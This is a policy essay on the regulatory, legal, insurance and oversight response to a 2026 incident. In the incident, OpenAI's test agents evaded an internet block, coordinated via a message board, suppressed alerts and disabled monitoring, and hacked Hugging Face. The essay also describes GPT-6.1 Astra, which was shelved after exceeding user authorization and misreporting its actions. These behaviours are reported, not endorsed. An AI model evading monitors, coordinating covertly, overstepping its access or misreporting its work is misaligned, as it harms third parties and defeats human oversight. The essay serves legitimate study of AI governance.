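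In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first test of the EU's AI rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests covered the companies' security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. These questions are sensible, but the office was still asking them three months after the attack.

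A committee inside OpenAI had the closest thing to a standing power to halt. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California that required the committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee can stop a release, but OpenAI never meant to release the experimental model, so a check at release would have come too late, if at all.

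### Will state laws survive?

American states could lose these powers if Congress overrides their laws with a federal one. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed a plan to do this through the annual defence bill, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

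President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December calling for a single, lighter national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* names the RAISE Act as a possible target. The administration objects to a patchwork of state rules, and the act's final version added to it by setting a 72-hour reporting deadline, while California's is 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley).

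Federal law had not replaced the state rules by the end of November 2026. Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts, and that reporting duties in the United States came largely from state law. In September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed an accord with the White House that committed them to four layers of controls and audits, though they could leave it more easily than they could avoid a law.

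Pre-emption wouldn't have to weaken reporting. SB 53 lets California accept a federal standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, and New York's new AI office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. Companies would benefit from filing one report instead of several. The danger is that Congress removes the state duties without creating a federal one.

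### California's case

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws much older than SB 53.

One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. California alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If so, the state doesn't have to prove that the attack did much damage, because it can argue that the assurances were misleading.

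The other claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. California argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and that other people shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves. The economists make the same complaint about companies that cut corners at other people's expense. California alleges that AI companies have a duty to develop their models safely, transparently and lawfully.

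California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June support this claim. California also blames a culture that puts growth before safety. That will be harder to prove, and the evidence will probably have to come from what managers wrote to one another at the time.

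Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a prosecutor with legal power to demand documents couldn't establish how often the company had lost control of its agents.

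OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed reports on the attack, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying misaligned behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed, after OpenAI's announcement, that their own agents had hacked companies during tests. These incidents make OpenAI look less unusual, but they also support California's argument that a careful developer would have expected trouble.

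California wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the danger, and to give up any profits it made from them. It also wants restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. But courts can also count misleading statements one by one. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson at only $1,250 per violation, because the company had made so many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

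The court orders may matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests better or monitor them continuously, which would give California a power over testing that its legislature did not include in SB 53. OpenAI can argue that it has already made these improvements, so no nuisance remains. A judge would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and that may change with the next model.

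California filed the suit 128 days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face. That is quick for a state investigation, but a final judgment could take years. For example, a public nuisance case that several California cities and counties brought over lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A court can order temporary measures much sooner if the state asks for them and shows that they are urgent.

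The suit may also affect what companies are willing to admit. California cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers may now advise it to publish less. A clear legal duty to report such incidents would help. Companies could still be sued over what they disclosed, but they would also risk a penalty for withholding it.

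The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that also demanded answers about the attack. In February 2026, months before the attack, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, so companies that promise more take on more legal risk.

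### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission has no special law on AI agents, so it is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded documents on the two companies' incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. People at other AI companies also received demands to testify.

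This inquiry is more serious than the FTC's 2025 study of companion chatbots because it concerns possible violations of the law. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It typically obtains an order or a settlement and seeks fines if the company breaks it.

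### Liability and the limits of bankruptcy

Civil damages can work without a regulator, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. OpenAI could easily pay for harm on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but making it do so is difficult. The main federal law against hacking requires intentional unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta explain that this is hard to apply when an agent acts without anyone's instruction. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but the victim has to want to sue and be able to show a loss. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said publicly that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

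Catastrophes create a different problem, because a company can never pay more than it has. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. Better safeguards would cost $200 million a year and lower the chance to 1 in 10,000. On average they would prevent

(0.001 − 0.0001) × $500 billion = $450 million

of damage a year, more than twice what they cost. If the company is worth $100 billion, however, bankruptcy limits its own losses, and the safeguards save it only

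(0.001 − 0.0001) × $100 billion = $90 million.

A company that cares only about profit won't buy them. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The leading AI companies are worth more than $100 billion, but much of that value reflects investors' hopes, which would disappear after a catastrophe. A bad enough disaster might also leave no courts to award damages.

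The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. In the example, $400 billion of the damage would go unpaid, which amounts to an average of $400 million a year. If the developer also had a 10% chance each year of a minor incident of the same kind, each incident would have to carry

$400 million ÷ 0.1 = $4 billion

in punitive damages to make up for it. This would give companies a strong reason to treat near misses seriously. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual losses, so legislatures would probably have to authorise anything like this. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred.

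### What insurers are doing

Insurers could enforce some of this care, because they lose money when their customers have accidents. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866 when exploding boilers were a common danger, inspected the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could charge more for agents without an automatic stop, or refuse to cover them.

In 2025 and 2026, however, many insurers prepared to avoid AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Businesses whose policies contain these exclusions have to bear the losses themselves or buy special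 cover.

Insurers mainly fear that many customers could suffer losses at once. A broker at Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at the same time. Fire insurance works because houses in different cities rarely burn down on the same day, but thousands of companies that rely on the same AI model could all fail together, for the same reason that identical AI checkers share a blind spot.

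Specialist insurers have begun to fill this gap in cover. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when a chatbot performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model before insuring it, so that both sides know how well it performed at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. A business that passes the audit can get cover for its AI agents.

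These policies are useful for everyday failures, such as a customer-service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't, but they are far too small for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. That much would pay for 0.06% of the damage in the example above. Insurance can even make a company less careful if the premium stays the same however the company behaves.

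AI companies could cover larger losses through a shared pool, as US nuclear operators do. Under a 1957 law, nuclear operators must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a pool, now worth about $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. However, $16 billion would cover only a small part of the losses in the worst AI cases, and there are fewer leading AI developers than nuclear plants to share the cost.

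### Faster powers to stop

Other industries show how quickly a government can act when it already has the power. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model three days later, before investigators had finished their work. It could do this because aircraft need its permission to fly, just as Cruise's cars needed California's. But the agency had the same power when another 737 MAX crashed less than five months earlier, and it let the planes keep flying.

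Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan for the leading developers would require risk assessments and testing by outsiders, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

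The power to block training would fill a gap by covering models that are never released, like OpenAI's experimental one. But to use it in time, the government would have needed to know about the message board and the unauthorised internet access, which only people inside the company knew about at the time. The waiting period also depends on someone finding the problem. OpenAI had 64 days between the first attempt to get around its internet block on 8 May and the break-in on 11 July, and didn't use that time to find it.

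Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for a regulator that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies can survive tests and delays that might ruin a new competitor. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, perhaps because they see the same danger or because they share an interest in keeping others out.

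Much of this depends on the details of the law. A threshold such as SB 53's $500 million in revenue would spare most newcomers but could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Amodei's waiting period would also slow Anthropic, so it would give the company an advantage only if its competitors lost more.

Capture could also happen without any law. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by the International Bar Association, sees an "imbalance of power" because governments lack the companies' expertise and don't know what happens inside the companies' models. Officials who depend on a company to explain its technology may find it hard to overrule that company. Conversely, a government could block training to punish a company it dislikes. Aviation regulators could misuse their power in the same way, which is one reason airlines can challenge their orders in court. An AI law could let officials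 stop a training run immediately but require them to justify the decision to a judge within days.

International commitments are even weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). An alert from OpenAI in late June could have helped Hugging Face. But the United States and China didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta, whose models had also hacked other companies during tests.

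## Outside evaluators inside AI companies and the pressure to release

Nobody outside OpenAI could have raised an alarm in May or June 2026, because only its staff knew about the agents' message board. Evaluators embedded in the company could have known too. Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, thinks this is far too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

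In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company computers and desks, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can make METR remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can't stop a training run or a release.

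Anthropic's loss of its veto is a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under METR's older terms. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, so the new terms will matter most when METR writes something that Anthropic would not want published.

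METR took no payment for its largest study of Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will directly pay its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's evaluators will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, and will also assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. But Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, so it depends on Anthropic for a tool as well as for income. In an October announcement, Anthropic itself listed financial and operational independence among the things an evaluator needs. The company acknowledges the problem with payment and says the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, but neither kind of funding exists yet.

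### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it presented on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with free access only to approved employees |
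| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | At first, only that one run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December, with no publication about models that only OpenAI uses |

The assessors can see some valuable material. METR can examine versions of the model saved during training, records of its actions and the monitors' records, and it sets its own priorities within the run. Transluce can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

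Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff it sends. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might sell to OpenAI later.

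OpenAI can ask Apollo to delay publication and remove confidential information. According to Apollo, an unfavourable finding isn't enough reason to remove anything, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns by talking to employees, which it can publish only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

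NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. If an on-call engineer who wasn't on the list had wanted to tell an Apollo evaluator in June that agents were leaving one another notes, Apollo would have had to involve OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four outside evaluators has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, so Apollo couldn't have read about the notes there either. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

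In July, Transluce's terms would also have prevented it from publishing findings about the experimental model behind the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. Transluce could still have given the findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full version of its report and can stop a release. Reporting to this committee is the closest any assessor comes to having the power to stop anything.

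Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and calls the pilot a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

### What access has shown

METR's work at Anthropic shows what evaluators can find when they see more than the public does. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its current models are safe enough. In its February 2026 report, it argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. Part of the report's evidence came from a small survey of staff about how they used the model, and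 Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The August report had a more important weakness. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR could read, the company added that it was plausible the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's main indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was only just true of that indicator, and METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

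In November, METR concluded that the published report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), saying she thought the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

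Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, without conceding that its current models had met the threshold. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped prompt the disclosure, though a company preparing to sell shares has its own legal reasons to make one.

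METR was quite uncertain about its central estimate and would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached the estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. They didn't try out the unreleased models. They had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

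The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, since publication might worsen the problem METR was studying. But a government body could receive the full evidence without passing it to competitors, as bank supervisors routinely do.

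METR and Redwood Research also had access to the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They tested it for three weeks and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the team that studied Anthropic's acceleration had discussed a role at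 the company and received a job offer. The person turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Bank supervisors have far more power than outside evaluators at AI companies, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that this may not be enough. The bank served technology start-ups and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of more than 80% of its deposits. California's banking regulator closed it on 10 March.

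Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by Michael Barr, of its own supervision. The Fed's supervisors had noticed many of the problems.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about how the bank prepared for a shortage of cash |
| May 2022 | Found its board, risk management and internal audit ineffective |
| August 2022 | Lowered its rating and began preparing an enforcement agreement |
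| November 2022 | Issued a finding about its model of interest-rate risk |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank failed with the agreement still unfinished |

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It had broken its own interest-rate risk limits on and off since at least 2017. In April 2022 it responded to bad results by changing the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller.

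Supervisors had the legal power to act but spent 16 months working through the usual stages. They had rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 while repeatedly noting weaknesses in how it handled risk, so a sudden crackdown would have contradicted their ratings. The review found that they tended to seek consensus and gather more evidence even when the weaknesses were clear. Staff also described pressure in the preceding years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one. The bank was growing quickly, and its move to a different supervisory team and stricter rules for large banks delayed action further.

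Lack of access was not among these causes, since supervisors could demand any document they wanted. The bank also could not choose or dismiss them. Despite these advantages, they took more than six months over an enforcement agreement, so evaluators who can only write a report will find it even harder to force a change. OpenAI's on-call staff had a similar problem in June 2026, when they understood what the agents were doing but let the test continue.

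Working inside a bank can also make supervisors too sympathetic to it. In 2009, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks and too slow to speak up. The on-site examiners depended particularly on the banks' goodwill for information, as METR depends on Anthropic's.

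METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can tell the public what it finds. American law keeps examiners' findings confidential, so Silicon Valley Bank's customers knew nothing about the bank's 31 open findings. The secrecy has a good reason, since publishing the findings could have started the run on the bank earlier. An AI company has no depositors, so a critical report is less likely to destroy it overnight.

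But a report takes time to write. METR published its conclusions about the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. The waiting period in Amodei's plan is only about 60 to 90 days, so a report that took as long as METR's could arrive after the next generation of models was already in use. An evaluator who finds something urgent would need to be able to warn someone with the power to act within hours.

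### Promises that gave way

Critics of outside checks doubt that an outside evaluator inside an AI company would act if the stakes were high enough. Several AI companies have loosened their safety commitments as competition has grown.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced that requirement with a narrower commitment. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

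OpenAI had added a similar condition to its safety framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

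Some changes to safety practices came suspiciously close to a release. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its most capable models to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as staff with lasting access to a model's weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for safety tests that had once taken months. Later that month, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, although its expert testers had doubts about the update.

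A weaker promise doesn't always mean weaker protection. Anthropic's 2026 policy gave up a promise to stop, but it also opened the company to more scrutiny by introducing the regular risk reports that METR has since criticised. A promise nobody expects a company to keep may also be less useful than a modest one that it does keep. But Anthropic made the change as it was becoming more likely that it would have to honour the old promise. If companies rewrite their rules whenever the rules start to constrain them, outsiders can't rely on those rules.

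### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

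Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, one test measures whether the model stays within what the user has authorised, and the other measures whether it accurately reports what it has done. A model that fails both is dangerous because it exceeds its authority and then misleads the people who might notice.

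OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, which is better evidence than a promise. Unlike with the GPT-4o update, the tests measured the relevant faults, and the people who ran them could persuade the company to stop.

But the circumstances made it easier to hold firm. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and another scandal would have been very expensive. It also had earlier models to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision may have set it back only a month or two. Holding firm would be harder with a model that is far ahead of its competitors, makes a lot of money and fails by a small margin.

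In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit, but his main complaint is that nobody outside the company made the decision to scrap the model. He argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI designed the tests, set the bar and judged the results. It could just as easily have lowered the bar, and the public would probably not have known.

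### Why neither company slows down alone

Companies can sincerely want to slow down and still not do it. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model, and three more months of testing would make the models much safer. The market is worth $20 billion, and they share it equally if they release at the same time. If only one waits for the tests, it gets $4 billion and the other gets $16 billion. Each company that skips the tests also adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $20 billion in lawsuits, bans and lost customers.

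If both skip the tests, the chance of a disaster is 30%, and each can expect

$10 billion − (0.30 × $20 billion) = $4 billion.

If only A skips them, A can expect $16 billion − $3 billion = $13 billion, and B gets $4 billion − $3 billion = $1 billion. The full set of results, in billions of dollars, is:

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 13 |
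| A releases now | A gets 13, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by releasing now whether B waits ($13 billion instead of $10 billion) or also releases now ($4 billion instead of $1 billion), and the same is true of B. So both release now and get $4 billion each, although each would have got $10 billion if both had waited. Neither has to be reckless or greedy for this to happen. The right-hand column illustrates the point Kaplan made about competitors.

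A large enough penalty changes the result. Releasing early gains a company $3 billion in either case, so a $4 billion fine that it was sure to pay would make waiting the better choice. If an inspector catches only half of all early releases, the fine has to be more than $6 billion. Without good verification, the fine needed to deter early release soon becomes larger than any government is likely to impose.

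A promise to wait only if the other company waits can also work, provided that each can see what the other is doing. The conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic added to their policies are therefore less cynical than they look. Such a condition lets every company lower its standards to those of the least careful one if nobody can verify anything, but with reliable verification it can hold them all to a slowdown.

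*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, called on the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter addresses the right obstacle, because the signatories' employers can't solve the problem individually. A government can also protect companies that agree to a delay from accusations of illegal collusion, and it can negotiate with China, which no company can do on its behalf.

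The example leaves out the advantage a company can gain by using a new model internally to build the next one, which is harder to see than a release. One of the most useful facts METR obtained at Anthropic was when each model became available to most employees, even if the public never got it. Brinsa points out that an observer who watches only public launches misses this stage. Any agreement to slow down would need these dates from every company, along with figures on how they use their computing power. Amodei has called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying a slowdown, but the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped midway would have been good practice for verifying one.

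### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could have trouble hiring enough experts to do this verification themselves. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want and license private organisations to check for them. AI companies would have to buy this service from one of the licensed organisations, which could pay competitive salaries and update their tests faster than a legislature can change a law. An organisation that did its job badly would lose its licence. SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would have given developers certified by such an organisation some protection in lawsuits, as an incentive to take part.

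Verifiers also compete for customers, which gives them a reason to be lenient. If one approves nine models in ten and another approves six, a company in a hurry will hire the first. The strict verifier then has to relax its standards or find other work. Critics have raised this objection to the FRONTIER Act's verification provision, arguing that a verifier loses independence when the company it checks both chooses and pays it.

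Outside evaluators can miss fraud, as one did in the European medical device industry. Manufacturers there choose and pay a licensed private body to check their quality controls. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, while the German body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance and didn't inspect the company's business records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

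The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Many of these auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

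An AI law could copy most of this. Companies would pay into a pool in proportion to their revenue, and a public agency would assign the verifier. Money shouldn't be an obstacle, given what Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest. Finding enough verifiers would be harder, since METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A kind of failure that METR doesn't know how to look for could go unnoticed at both.

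Measurements are also harder to repeat than in Gujarat, where a second auditor could return to the same chimney with the same instrument, because no instrument measures whether a model is misaligned. A verifier can more easily check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether monitors cover every training run and whether anyone acted on the monitors' alerts. Those checks would have revealed a great deal at OpenAI in June, but the verifier could have stopped the test only if the law had required its approval to continue.

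## AI systems that police other AI systems

Human oversight can be slow (METR took almost four months to report on the models Anthropic had in July 2026), and people who approve an agent's actions one by one soon stop reading them. Software can check every action without getting tired. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, January 2026) proposes governing AI agents roughly as a state governs companies, with public rules, evidence and penalties that would exist outside the agents and apply whatever the agents' goals are.

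### A public rulebook

The rulebook lists every standing an agent can have, the evidence that changes its standing, the penalties each standing carries, and how the agent can return to good standing. Suppose agents buy electricity for factories and must not coordinate their bids. The first time there is evidence in the records that two of them have coordinated, both get a warning. The second time they pay a fine, and the third time they can't trade for a day. Ten days of independent bidding clears their record.

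Two programs apply the rules. The Oracle compares public records, such as logs of actions and messages, with the rulebook and opens a case when it finds a violation. The Controller imposes the penalty and can take only the steps listed in the rulebook. A human regulator can later check why the Controller suspended an agent by reading a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

Pierucci and colleagues use a distinction between norms and rules from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm states who must do what and when, while a rule also states what happens to anyone who doesn't. On this view, training and written instructions give an agent only norms, which it may ignore when they get in the way of its goal.

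The simplest rulebook gives each agent one of two standings, active or suspended. It needs only about three settings, but an agent that misprices one item gets the same suspension as a cartel. A rulebook with four standings (active, warned, fined and suspended) can treat the two differently, but it has at least 18 settings that could be set wrong.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that checking the rules is much easier than checking the agents. Among 1,000 agents there are

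1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

pairs that might behave badly together even if each agent behaves well alone. A rulebook needs checking only once, after which the institution has to keep track of 1,000 standings. This seems too optimistic, because the pairs come back as soon as the Oracle looks for evidence. To find agents that are working together it has to compare their records, and about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A rulebook also covers only the harms that its authors thought of.

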